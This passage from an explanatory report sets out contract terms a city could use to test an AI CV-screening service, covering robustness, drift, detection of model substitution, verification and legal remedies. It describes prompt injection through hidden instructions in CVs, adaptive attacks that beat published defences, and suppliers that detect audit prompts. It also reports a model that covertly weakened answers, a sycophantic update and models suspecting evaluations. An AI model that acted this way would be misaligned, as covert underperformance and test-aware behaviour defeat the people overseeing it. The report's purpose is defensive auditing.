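This division is debatable, but it puts each risk on the party better able to handle it. The city knows about its recruitment campaigns before they start and can warn the supplier. The supplier can spread the cost of learning about a new licence over all its customers.

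Checking scores on new applications requires fresh assessments. If recruiters reread 250 random applications each quarter, they would spend about 21 hours and measure agreement to within about 2.7 percentage points. The city would probably need to combine a year's results to detect a fall in agreement from 95% to 93%.

Changes in the applicants themselves show up sooner, because nobody has to decide who was qualified. Lenders track such changes with the population stability index, which adds up this quantity over all categories of people:

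```
(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)
```

When school leavers go from 10% to 40% of applicants, the index is 0.54. Lenders commonly treat anything above 0.25 as a major shift. The city could use the index to start a review, but it shouldn't attach a credit to it, because a new mix of applicants may do no harm.

### What a mathematical guarantee covers

An attacker looks for a single change to the input that makes the model fail, so good average performance on altered inputs offers little protection. For some kinds of change, though, a supplier can prove that no attack will succeed.

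One of the main methods is randomised smoothing. The service makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change by an attacker gets lost in the much larger noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change the vote can withstand. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the winning answer's share of the votes and p_B the runner-up's share, no change smaller than this radius can alter the result:

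```
radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))
```

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose the service adds noise with σ = 0.5 to copies of a CV image, then rejects 90% of the copies and shortlists 10%. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof works because the cloud of noisy copies around an image mostly overlaps with the cloud around a slightly changed version. This limits how many votes the winning class can lose, whatever the classifier, and in the worst case the vote reaches a tie at a distance of 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone can't guarantee a larger radius. In practice the supplier has to estimate the shares from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 copies agree, the supplier can be 95% confident that p_A is at least about 0.88, which cuts the radius to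 about 0.6.

The radius measures distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel. A radius of 0.64 allows an attacker to change 1,000 pixels by about five brightness levels each, out of 255. That covers faint specks on a scan, but not normally a page scanned one degree crooked, because the edges of nearly every letter would move.

The guarantee is even less useful for text, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. The service should treat "has a licence" and "has no licence" differently, although only one short word has changed, but it should treat a CV the same after a complete rewording that keeps the facts. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that researchers have extended smoothing to regions of other shapes. Somebody still has to define "small" in numbers, though, and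 no simple count of changed words or letters tracks the meaning of a CV.

Smoothing also reduces accuracy. The image classifier that Cohen and colleagues tuned for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of ordinary images correctly and provably kept the right answer for 49%. For a radius of 3.0, the figures were 44% and 12%. Newer methods do better, but the same survey cites several results that point to an inherent trade-off. Speed is the main practical weakness, according to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024). With 1,000 noisy copies of each application, the city's service would have to run its model 5.5 million times a month.

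A certified radius would suit an SLA because both sides could agree on how to calculate it. But it guarantees only that the model's answer won't change when the input changes by less than that radius, so even a wrong decision to reject an applicant could be certified.

### What 300 failed attacks show

The attack that probably matters most to the city is prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in content that a model will read. An applicant might hide an instruction in a CV to shortlist the applicant. Nobody can certify that a language model will resist every such instruction, so a promise of robustness has to be based on tests.

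Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. The city can therefore be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%. For larger tests, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.

| Attempts without a success | Highest success rate still plausible, at 95% confidence |
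|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If 110 of the city's 5,500 applicants tried an attack each month, a 1% success rate would let about one of them through.

The limit also applies to developers' published results. The Decoder reports that browser attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios are treated as a random sample, this supports a success rate below 2.3%, which is good but doesn't establish that the rate is zero.

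The calculation holds only for attacks like the ones in the test. Cohen and colleagues note that surviving a test shows only that a specific attack failed to find a weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the success of attacks depended heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

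Those figures also suggest that the attempts weren't independent. If each attempt had a separate 17.8% chance of success, 200 attempts would almost certainly have produced at least one success. Some scenarios were probably easy to attack and others nearly impossible. The city would therefore learn much less from 300 attempts on three CVs than from one attempt on each of 300 CVs.

### Attackers who adapt

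Withstanding a fixed list of attacks is especially weak evidence of robustness, because real attackers change their approach when it fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences had let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a standard fixed list but let through more than 95% of the adapted ones. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also ran a competition in which over 500 people took part and beat the defences in every scenario.

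Other results are similar. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks beat each of the eight defences tested more than half the time. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence setups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was a filter in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user saw it and let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks.

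The filter may not work as well for the city. The attackers in that test wanted the model to reveal a secret, and ordinary code can search a response for a known secret. An applicant wants the model to respond "shortlist", which a filter can't simply block because it is the right response for some CVs. The points system from the discussion of explanations would offer more protection, because code would add up the points and ignore any instruction to shortlist. An attacker could still try to corrupt the facts the model extracts.

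The city's applicants are also weaker attackers than these researchers. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who know everything about a model, those who can see its scores, and those who see only its final output. Their attackers could also use a great deal of computing power. An applicant sees only a final decision, perhaps weeks later, and can't easily try 200 times. But somebody could buy the same screening product, practise on it and sell what works to thousands of applicants. The threat model should therefore give the tester at least the access a customer has.

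### The developers' own figures

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, whose system card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, reports on a benchmark run by the testing company Gray Swan. The benchmark's attacks come from public competitions. These are the chances that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
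|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best from another developer | Not stated | Not stated | 9.2% |
| Most other developers' models | Not stated | Not stated | 24% to 53% |

These figures suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test.

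Still, the city shouldn't copy 1.0% into its contract. The success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% when Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, but 4.8% for the same model by September. The later report covered 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios, which probably explains most of the rise. A supplier that had promised to stay below 3% would have breached its contract without changing anything, so the contract has to name the test version.

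The Gray Swan attacks also target a different kind of harm, such as stealing private data, destroying files or moving money. A model that refuses to email a stranger the city's records might still be swayed by a flattering note in a CV. Anthropic itself warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

The figures reflect the safeguards around the model as well as the model itself. In 23% of the Fable 5.1 runs, Anthropic's safety filters passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. A screening company that rents the model without those safeguards may face the higher attack success rate.

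Buyers can't easily compare developers either. A mid-2026 table by VentureBeat lists four settings in which Anthropic published prompt-injection tests, one for OpenAI and none for Google. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted direct attacks well but failed more often when the attack arrived through tools or outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A CV is outside content, so the city would need the results for that kind of attack.

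The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, ten weeks after the card.

### How security contracts handle the problem

Buyers of ordinary software have the same difficulty, because no honest supplier can promise that nobody will ever break in. Instead, their contracts usually require the supplier to maintain listed protections, pay for regular attack tests, fix flaws by deadlines that depend on their severity, and report a break-in within a day or a few days. The supplier more often owes money for late or missing work than for the break-in itself. Public bodies set themselves similar deadlines. In 2019 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave federal agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in systems exposed to the internet and 30 days to fix the next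 most serious ones.

This approach suits AI fairly well. The EU clauses already tend toward it: Annex H lists protective measures, and Article 8 requires only "appropriate" robustness. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has admitted developers may never fully solve prompt injection, so a duty to respond quickly is more realistic than a promise of immunity.

But a patch gives less assurance for a model than for ordinary software. A programmer can often find the faulty line, correct it and confirm that the attack no longer works. If a model supplier blocks one hidden instruction, a slightly different wording may still work. The screening company also can't retrain a model it rents, so it would have to add a filter, switch models or send suspicious applications to a person.

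### A draft robustness line

The city could combine minimum scores on fixed tests with deadlines for dealing with anything new.

1. Each quarter the city submits 1,000 past applications and four altered copies of each: a crooked scan, a phone photograph, a two-column layout and a truthful rewording. The supplier owes $10,000 if the results show, with 95% confidence, that the service agrees with the recruiters on fewer than 92% of the copies of any one kind.
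2. The supplier owes $10,000 if agreement on the originals falls more than two points below its level at acceptance. If only the results on new applications get worse, the parties divide the risk as in the table on drift.
3. Each quarter the city adds known attacks to 300 applications that the service has rejected. The supplier owes $10,000 if three or more of them reach the shortlist.
4. Once a year, and after any change of model, an outside tester spends ten days looking for new attacks, with the access of an ordinary customer. A success costs the supplier nothing by itself.
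5. When the supplier learns of an attack that works, whether on this customer or another, it tells the city within 72 hours. Within two working days it sends suspicious applications to a recruiter, and within 15 days it blocks the attack. It owes $10,000 for each deadline it misses.

Under the first term, the supplier would owe the credit at 95 or more disagreements out of 1,000. A service whose true rate of agreement with recruiters was 90% would reach that number in about 72% of quarters, and a service with a true rate of 88% would reach it in almost every quarter.

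The third term allows two successful attacks because even a very good service will sometimes fail. At a true rate of 0.1%, Fable 5.1's figure for a single attempt, at least one of 300 attacks would succeed in about 26% of quarters, but three or more would succeed in 0.4%. At a true rate of 2%, the credit would be due in about 94% of quarters. As with the test of explanations, the city should first replace any application that passes when resubmitted unchanged.

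The supplier owes no service credit for the tester's new attacks because the result depends as much on the tester's skill as on the service. If it did, a city that wanted $10,000 could hire a better tester, and the supplier could not price that risk. The supplier would also have a reason to argue for an unskilled tester.

To check a patch, the tester should try 100 fresh variations of the attack. If all of them fail, the city can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such variations still work.

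The city should also repeat the altered-copy test after each patch, because a defence against attackers can hurt honest applicants. A filter that rejects every CV with invisible text would stop many hidden instructions, but it would also reject honest applicants' CVs. Some templates leave invisible text by accident, and documents made for screen readers can contain descriptions that never appear on the page.

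## Can the buyer check what it receives?

Nearly all the draft terms depend on the city sending test applications to the service. These tests are useful only if the system that answers them is also the one that reads real applications. A supplier could deliberately switch to a cheaper model once the tests are over, or its system could change unintentionally because the company that provides its model has changed something.

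### Detecting a different model

Model substitution means serving a different or altered model under the name of the one the customer bought. A supplier might serve a smaller model, or a quantised version of the one it sold, which stores the model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test that needs only the text a model writes. The tester sends about 25 prompts, ten times each, to the suspect service and to a copy known to be genuine. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions where the text matches, then calculates:

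```
difference = average match among genuine answers
           + average match among suspect answers
           − 2 × average match between genuine and suspect answers
```

Suppose two genuine answers match in 12 places on average, and so do two suspect answers, but a genuine answer and a suspect one match in only nine. The difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. The tester then shuffles the answers between the two groups many times, recalculating the difference each time, to see whether chance could explain a 6. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the two services probably differ.

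In simulations, the test's median detection rate for quantised and watermarked models was about 77%. Gao and colleagues then ran the test on 31 services from nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven didn't match the models Meta had published, and each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its services passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say the company didn't see the results before publication.

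Different software settings can cause a mismatch, so one doesn't prove fraud or even worse answers. The test was also weak at detecting the mildest form of quantisation. It needs a genuine copy of the model, which anyone can download for Llama but not for Claude or GPT. For those models, the tester has to compare the service's answers with its past ones or with those from the developer's own service.

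A dishonest supplier can also mix a quantised model's answers with the original model's. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that when a quantised model wrote only 20% of the answers, the same test did no better than chance. Software trained to recognise a quantised model's style was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is didn't help much either, because the answer usually gave only the model's family name, and a hidden instruction could replace that name with another.

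Newer methods do somewhat better. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) examines conversations in which a reseller replaces some of the later answers. After eight answers, its test caught the reseller about 35% of the time when the reseller had replaced a quarter of them, 78% when it had replaced half, and every time when it had replaced them all. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses the fact that a legitimate change of settings shifts all the answers a little, while partial substitution adds a few that the claimed model would rarely write. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also tries to estimate the share of requests that a reseller has diverted.

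Some resellers fail such tests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that the models one unofficial reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave measurably different answers from the official versions on two benchmarks. It also warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the answers the tester collected.

Log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote, reveal much more. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used them to detect a single extra training step. But only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, provided them. Cai and colleagues report that neither Anthropic nor Amazon's Bedrock provided them in March 2025.

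The city's problem is simpler because it is buying a screening product and needs to know only whether that product has changed since the city accepted it, not which model is inside. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the same question. The robustness terms already have the city resubmit 1,000 past applications each quarter, so it can check for changes by comparing the new decisions with the old ones.

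Suppose random variation alone changes 5% of decisions, and a cheaper model would change 15%. The city investigates if at least 62 of the 1,000 decisions differ.

| Share of applications sent to the cheaper model | Changed decisions expected | Chance that the city investigates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5% |
| 5% | 55 | 18% |
| 20% | 70 | 85% |
| All | 150 | Almost certain |

So the city would probably notice a substitution large enough to save the supplier much money. It would also raise a false alarm about once every five years, so it should investigate a high count before claiming a credit.

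### Changes that nobody announced

Accidental changes are better documented than deliberate substitution, because the providers have published reports on several of them.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) describes a bug that degraded some of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September 2025, and a second bug that affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Both bugs affected companies that build products on these models. In a later account quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic attributed the problems to three infrastructure bugs in total and said it never lowers quality to cope with demand.

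If the city had run its quarterly tests on 1 July and 1 October, it would have missed both bugs, even though they would have affected about a month's applications between those dates. The city would do better to send about 11 test applications a day, because a month-long fault would then affect about a third of the quarter's sample.

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding tool. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large cause, but did find slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Earlier that year, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI, 2025).

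A service can get worse even if the underlying model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding tool in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning and explained this to users in the product. Then a bug made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to keep answers short made its code worse. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with that instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop. Customers who used the models directly weren't affected.

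The city's supplier also adds its own instructions and settings to a model, so a contract that requires notice only of a new model would not cover changes to them. The duty to give notice should extend to the instructions, the settings and any filters.

Some changes are too rare for any practical test to find. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card and estimated that it affected 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) quotes the original wording, which said that fewer than 0.1% of organisations accounted for most of those requests. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised, and by 11 June it had revised the card to describe a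 switch to an Opus model instead.

That restriction did not concern hiring, but a hidden change at the same rate would affect about two of the city's 5,500 applications a month. A random test of 1,000 applications would have only a 26% chance of including at least one affected application, so the city would have to rely on the supplier to disclose the change.

Providers can also announce that they are replacing a model but keep accepting requests under its old name. In September 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gave four days' notice that it would answer requests for its V4 Pro model with V4.1 Flash. It dropped the plan before the deadline, according to Yotta Labs (2026). If it hadn't, a screening company that missed the notice would have kept requesting V4 Pro and received V4.1 Flash.

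### What access a check needs

| Access | What the city can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of the service | Decisions on test applications | The supplier treats real applications differently |
| Logs | The score and model version recorded for each real application | The supplier records something false |
| Inspection at the supplier's offices | Instructions, settings, bills and a live demonstration | The supplier changes the system after the visit |
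| Full access to the model | Its internal workings and how its developer trained it | The supplier rents the model and can't grant access |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to send inputs and read outputs. With access to a model's weights, an auditor can search systematically for inputs that make the model fail and examine its internal workings. They also want auditors to see documentation, data, and the developer's own test results, and suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards to protect trade secrets.

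The argument for deeper access is strong when an auditor is looking for unknown dangers. It is weaker for most of the city's terms, because the paired fairness test, the test of explanations and the altered-copy test need only inputs and outputs. The city mainly needs deeper access to find out why a test failed and to confirm that real applications go through the system it tested.

Logs and bills are the cheapest way to confirm that. Chraiti and Saimler propose keeping a record for each AI session of the model version, where it runs and how long the commitment lasts. The city could ask for a similar record for every application. To keep the supplier from editing the records unnoticed, the contract could require it to send the city a cryptographic hash of each day's log. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any edit to the file changes it.

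A hash doesn't show that the log was true when it was written. But if the log records that Claude Opus 5.5 read 5,500 applications in March, the supplier's bill from Anthropic should show roughly that much use of Opus 5.5. An inspector could compare the two in an afternoon without seeing any trade secrets.

### Suppliers that recognise a test

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. AI suppliers could do much the same. Cai and colleagues describe a supplier that compares incoming requests with well-known benchmarks, sends any matches to the genuine model, and uses a cheaper one for everything else. They say this "can trivially defeat" checks based on known prompts, which seems right. The trick against LIME and SHAP also relied on recognising test data.

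Every application reaches the supplier through the city, so the city can mix all its tests in with real applications, as it does with the paired CVs. It would have to remove the test applications from the shortlists before recruiters see them, and leave them out of the selection rates.

The buyer can also test directly whether the supplier treats audits differently from ordinary applications. Each quarter it could take 200 real applications that the service has already processed and resubmit them as an announced audit. It would first change harmless details, such as the street address, to keep the supplier from recognising the applications and returning its earlier decisions. If the same model handled both rounds, about ten decisions should differ through random variation. If a cheaper model had made the original decisions and the genuine one handled the audit, about 30 would differ.

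### Tests that wear out

A test can also stop measuring what it used to. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, was for a time a standard measure of how well models write code. By February 2026 OpenAI had concluded that it was no longer useful, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions.

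Both faults could affect the city's 1,000 past applications. The supplier receives all of them the first time the city runs the test, so they are secret only for that first run. The supplier might store them and later use them in training, even without meaning to cheat. Some of the recruiters' assessments will also be wrong, and a service will lose a point whenever it correctly disagrees with one of them.

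The city could replace 250 of the applications each quarter and compare the service's scores on the old and new ones. If the service agreed with the recruiters on 97% of the 750 old applications but only 91% of the 250 new ones, the gap would be about three times its standard error. The service would then probably have learned the old applications, unless the new ones were harder. The new applications needn't cost extra, because the recruiters already assess 250 recent ones each quarter to check for drift.

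Secrecy also creates a problem for the supplier, which can't contest a result it can't examine. GSA's undisclosed benchmarks have already illustrated this. The city could give the supplier the 250 retired applications and the recruiters' assessments of them each quarter. If the supplier showed that 20 of those assessments were wrong, the parties could correct the score. The city could also send the supplier a hash of the complete test set before each test. When the city later revealed the applications, the supplier could confirm that nobody had changed them after seeing the results.

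Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

### Proving fairness without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a supplier prove a mathematical statement about its model while keeping the model secret. For a fairness term, it would work like this:

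1. The supplier publishes a commitment to its model. This is a code that, like a hash, fixes every weight without revealing any of them.
2. The parties agree on a statement to prove, for example that the model's selection rates for two groups differ by at most one percentage point on a particular set of applications.
3. The supplier runs the calculation and converts each step into equations. From these it produces a short proof that it did the calculation correctly with the committed weights.
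4. The city checks the proof with a computer program. A supplier that cheated would have a negligible chance of passing.
5. For every real application, the supplier provides another proof, showing that the committed model made the decision.

Without the fifth step, the supplier could prove that one model is fair and use another.

These proofs can take a long time to compute. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image classifier. *FairZK* (2025) calculates an upper limit on unfairness from the model's weights and summary statistics about the people concerned, without running the model. Proving that limit took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. Even the small Llama model with eight billion parameters is about 170 times as large. The calculated limit may also be well above the model's actual unfairness, so a fair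 model could fail the check.

It is now possible to prove single decisions by larger models. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 5,500 applications a month would take 1,375 hours, which would keep two machines running almost continuously. That might be affordable, but the supplier would have to use a model of that size and have its weights. A supplier that rents Claude or GPT doesn't have the weights, so it can't produce these proofs.

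### Running the test in secure hardware

Secure hardware is much closer to practical use. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner can't read or alter. Nvidia has built the feature into its recent AI chips. A test would go like this:

1. The chip maker puts a secret key in each chip.
2. The supplier loads its model and software into the protected area, and the chip calculates a hash of everything loaded.
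3. The chip signs the hash with its key.
4. The city checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the version it accepted.
5. The city sends its test applications in encrypted form, and the protected area returns signed results.

This arrangement hides the test from the supplier and the model from the city. If the service also handles real applications this way, the signed hash shows that the tested version processed them.

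Cai and colleagues measured how much slower the secure version of a Llama model with eight billion parameters ran on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, it processed text about 3% more slowly, and users waited 16% longer for the first token. With one request at a time, it was about 15% slower. These delays hardly matter for a service that has days to read each application.

The parties would still have to trust the chip maker, and trust that the supplier can't extract the key even though the machine may be in its own building. A hash is of little use unless somebody has examined the software it identifies, so Cai and colleagues want that software's components to be open source. The main obstacle is that the company running the model has to offer the feature. The city's supplier could do this with an open model on its own servers, but if it rented a model, it would depend on the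 developer to offer the feature.

Neither method shows whether the data is good. If the supplier chose the test applications, a valid proof could show that its model is fair to 1,000 people who don't resemble the city's applicants. If the recruiters' assessments were biased, secure hardware would accurately measure agreement with those biased assessments. The methods also don't show where the training data came from, unless the supplier includes the training process in the proof or runs it in the protected area. The city therefore still needs someone to choose and check the data.

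### Who does what, and what it costs

The supplier is best placed to monitor the company that provides its model, because it uses that model all day. It should run a small fixed test daily, record the model version with every decision, and report any changes. The city should supply applications and assessments, because it knows its jobs and applicants. An independent tester should hold the secret test set, run the tests, inspect the logs, and settle disputes over marking.

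The city should choose the tester and receive the report directly, even if the supplier pays. Otherwise the supplier could keep a bad result private, as some New York employers did.

The contract should also make test applications free, or limit their price to what the supplier pays to run them. Under the draft terms, the city would submit about 30,000 a year, nearly half the number of real applications. At the contract's average of $18 each, they would cost about $545,000 a year.

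Suppose the tester charges $1,500 a day and needs 25 days a year: 10 to look for new attacks, 12 for the quarterly tests and 3 for logs and bills. That comes to $37,500. The recruiters would spend about 167 hours on assessments, which adds about $8,300 at $50 an hour. The total is about $46,000, just under 4% of what the city pays for the service.

Testing would be much harder for a small buyer to afford, because the number of tests needed for a given precision doesn't depend on the buyer's size. A town with a tenth of the city's applications, paying a tenth of its fee, or $120,000 a year, would still need about $46,000 for testing, which is 38% of the price. If 20 such towns shared one tester, each would pay about $1,900 for the tester and $8,300 for its own recruiters' time, or about 8.5% of the price. But the supplier would have to run the same version, with the same instructions and settings,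 for all 20. Otherwise the shared tests would be weak evidence about the service any one town receives.

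## Does a breach cost the supplier anything?

The city could spend $46,000 a year on testing, prove that its supplier broke a term, and still get very little. To enforce a term, the city has to convince a court that the term has a definite meaning and that the supplier broke it. The contract or the general law must then provide a remedy.

### How definite a term has to be

Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American case law, a term is certain enough if it gives a court a basis for deciding whether a breach occurred and what remedy is appropriate. English courts take a similar approach and try to give effect to a term that both sides meant to be binding.

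The duty in the EU model clauses to achieve an "appropriate level" of robustness would probably pass this test, because judges often decide what is reasonable or appropriate. Proving a breach is harder. Suppose the service agrees with the city's recruiters on 88% of 1,000 scanned applications. The city's expert testifies that good products reach 92%, the supplier's expert says 85% is normal, and a judge who has never tested a CV screener has to choose between them. Under the draft robustness line, the parties would only have to count the errors. The service got 120 scans wrong, and the supplier owes the credit at 95 errors.

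A court can still enforce a vague standard if the evidence is one-sided. Under a contract between Indiana and IBM, one measure of IBM's performance was whether the state found it satisfactory. In *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016), the Indiana Supreme Court asked whether a reasonable person in the state's position would have been satisfied, so the state couldn't win just by saying it was unhappy. The state won the point because IBM executives had admitted that it had good reason to be dissatisfied. A city that claims a supplier's model is unfair can't count on having similar admissions.

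### What each remedy is worth

| Remedy | What the city has to show | What the supplier loses |
|---|---|---|
| Service credit | A missed objective | $10,000 |
| Liquidated damages | The breach named in the clause | The fixed sum |
| General damages | A breach, a loss, and that one caused the other | The city's proven loss, up to any cap |
| Repair | A defect the supplier has agreed to fix | The cost of fixing it |
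| Suspension | Whatever the contract requires | $100,000 in fees a month |
| Termination | A serious breach, or an event named in the contract | All future fees |

The credit is the easiest remedy to claim, but it may cover only a small part of the city's loss. Suppose one month's shortlists turn out to be biased. If recruiters cost $50 an hour, rereading all 5,500 applications at five minutes each would cost about $23,000. If the city expected a legal challenge, it would instead want two recruiters to spend perhaps 15 minutes each on every application, which would cost $137,500. If it then spent $250,000 defending a discrimination claim and had to pay 200 applicants $20,000 each, the total would be about $4.4 million, or nearly 440 times the credit.

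General damages could cover that loss, but until somebody sues, the city might be able to prove little beyond the cost of rescreening.

Neither remedy makes the supplier improve its service, so the contract should also include a duty to repair. Mack suggests retraining the model as one repair. A supplier that rents its model could instead change the model's instructions or switch to another model. US federal service contracts often let the agency make a contractor redo defective work at no extra charge, or cut the price if redoing it wouldn't help. The city could likewise require the supplier to rerun a month's applications through a corrected service, although this would help applicants only if the city hadn't yet filled the jobs.

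The city shouldn't rely on a court to order the repair. The UK Supreme Court noted in *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015) that courts ordinarily refuse to order performance when damages would be adequate. A safer contract specifies what happens if the supplier misses the repair deadline.

Suspension is one possibility. A quick reading by hand would cost the city less than the monthly fee, although the city might struggle to find enough recruiters at short notice.

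Termination is the strongest threat. If the city ended a three-year contract after the first year, the supplier would lose $2.4 million in future fees, equal to 240 credits. But a court might not accept one failed test as grounds for termination. The contract could let the city terminate if the supplier fails the same test in two of four consecutive quarters. A supplier whose stated changes worked exactly 90% of the time, the minimum in the draft explainability line, would fail twice by bad luck in only about 1% of years.

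### Fixed sums and the rule against penalties

Liquidated damages save the city from having to prove its loss, but courts won't enforce a fixed sum that amounts to a penalty. Under the modern English rule, set by the UK Supreme Court in *Cavendish*, a sum is a penalty if it is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" the innocent party has in performance, and that interest can go beyond compensation.

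Two older cases discussed in the judgment are useful for fairness. In *Clydebank* (1904), a shipbuilder had agreed to pay the Spanish government £500 for each week that it delivered torpedo boats late. The builder argued that the delay had caused no measurable loss because a warship earns nothing, but the House of Lords upheld the clause. In *Dunlop* (1915), a garage had to pay £5 for each tyre it sold below the list price. One such sale might have cost Dunlop nothing directly, but the company had an interest in protecting its whole distribution system.

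An unfair shortlist may likewise cause the city no measurable financial loss. But the city has a legal duty not to discriminate, and it needs people to trust its hiring enough to apply. An English court would therefore probably enforce a moderate fixed sum for the breach. The UK Supreme Court also presumes that well-advised parties of similar bargaining power are the best judges of what is legitimate, which should help a city that negotiated its terms with a screening company.

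American courts usually ask whether the sum is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and how hard that loss is to prove. The difficulty of proof helps the city, but this test focuses more on loss than the English one does, so the city should write down how it reached its figure. For a failed bias test, the figure might include $23,000 for quickly rereading one month's applications and $7,500 for five days of an independent tester's time, or about $30,000 in total. If the city thought one such breach in 50 would lead to a $4 million claim, it could add $80,000.

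A sum of $30,000 should be easy to defend. At $110,000, the supplier could argue that the city had guessed the risk of a lawsuit. A charge of $1 million for a gap of slightly more than one percentage point would almost certainly be a penalty. The $10,000 credit is well below the amounts that risk being treated as one.

The city should be careful about using one figure for every breach, though. In *Dunlop*, Lord Dunedin proposed a presumption that a sum is a penalty if it is payable for breaches of very different seriousness. It was only a presumption, and the court upheld the clause in *Dunlop* even though it worked that way. But if the city raised every payment in the draft terms to $110,000, it would struggle to justify charging that much for a few late explanations.

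The parties can also avoid the English rule by pricing the service differently, because the rule applies only to sums payable on a breach. The city could pay $90,000 a month plus $10,000 for each month in which the service meets its objectives. The UK Supreme Court gives payments that vary with the standard of performance as an example of terms outside the rule, although judges look at what a clause does and not just what it is called. Australia's rule can apply even without a breach. In many European countries, a court can reduce an excessive sum instead of refusing to enforce it.

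### Sole remedies and liability caps

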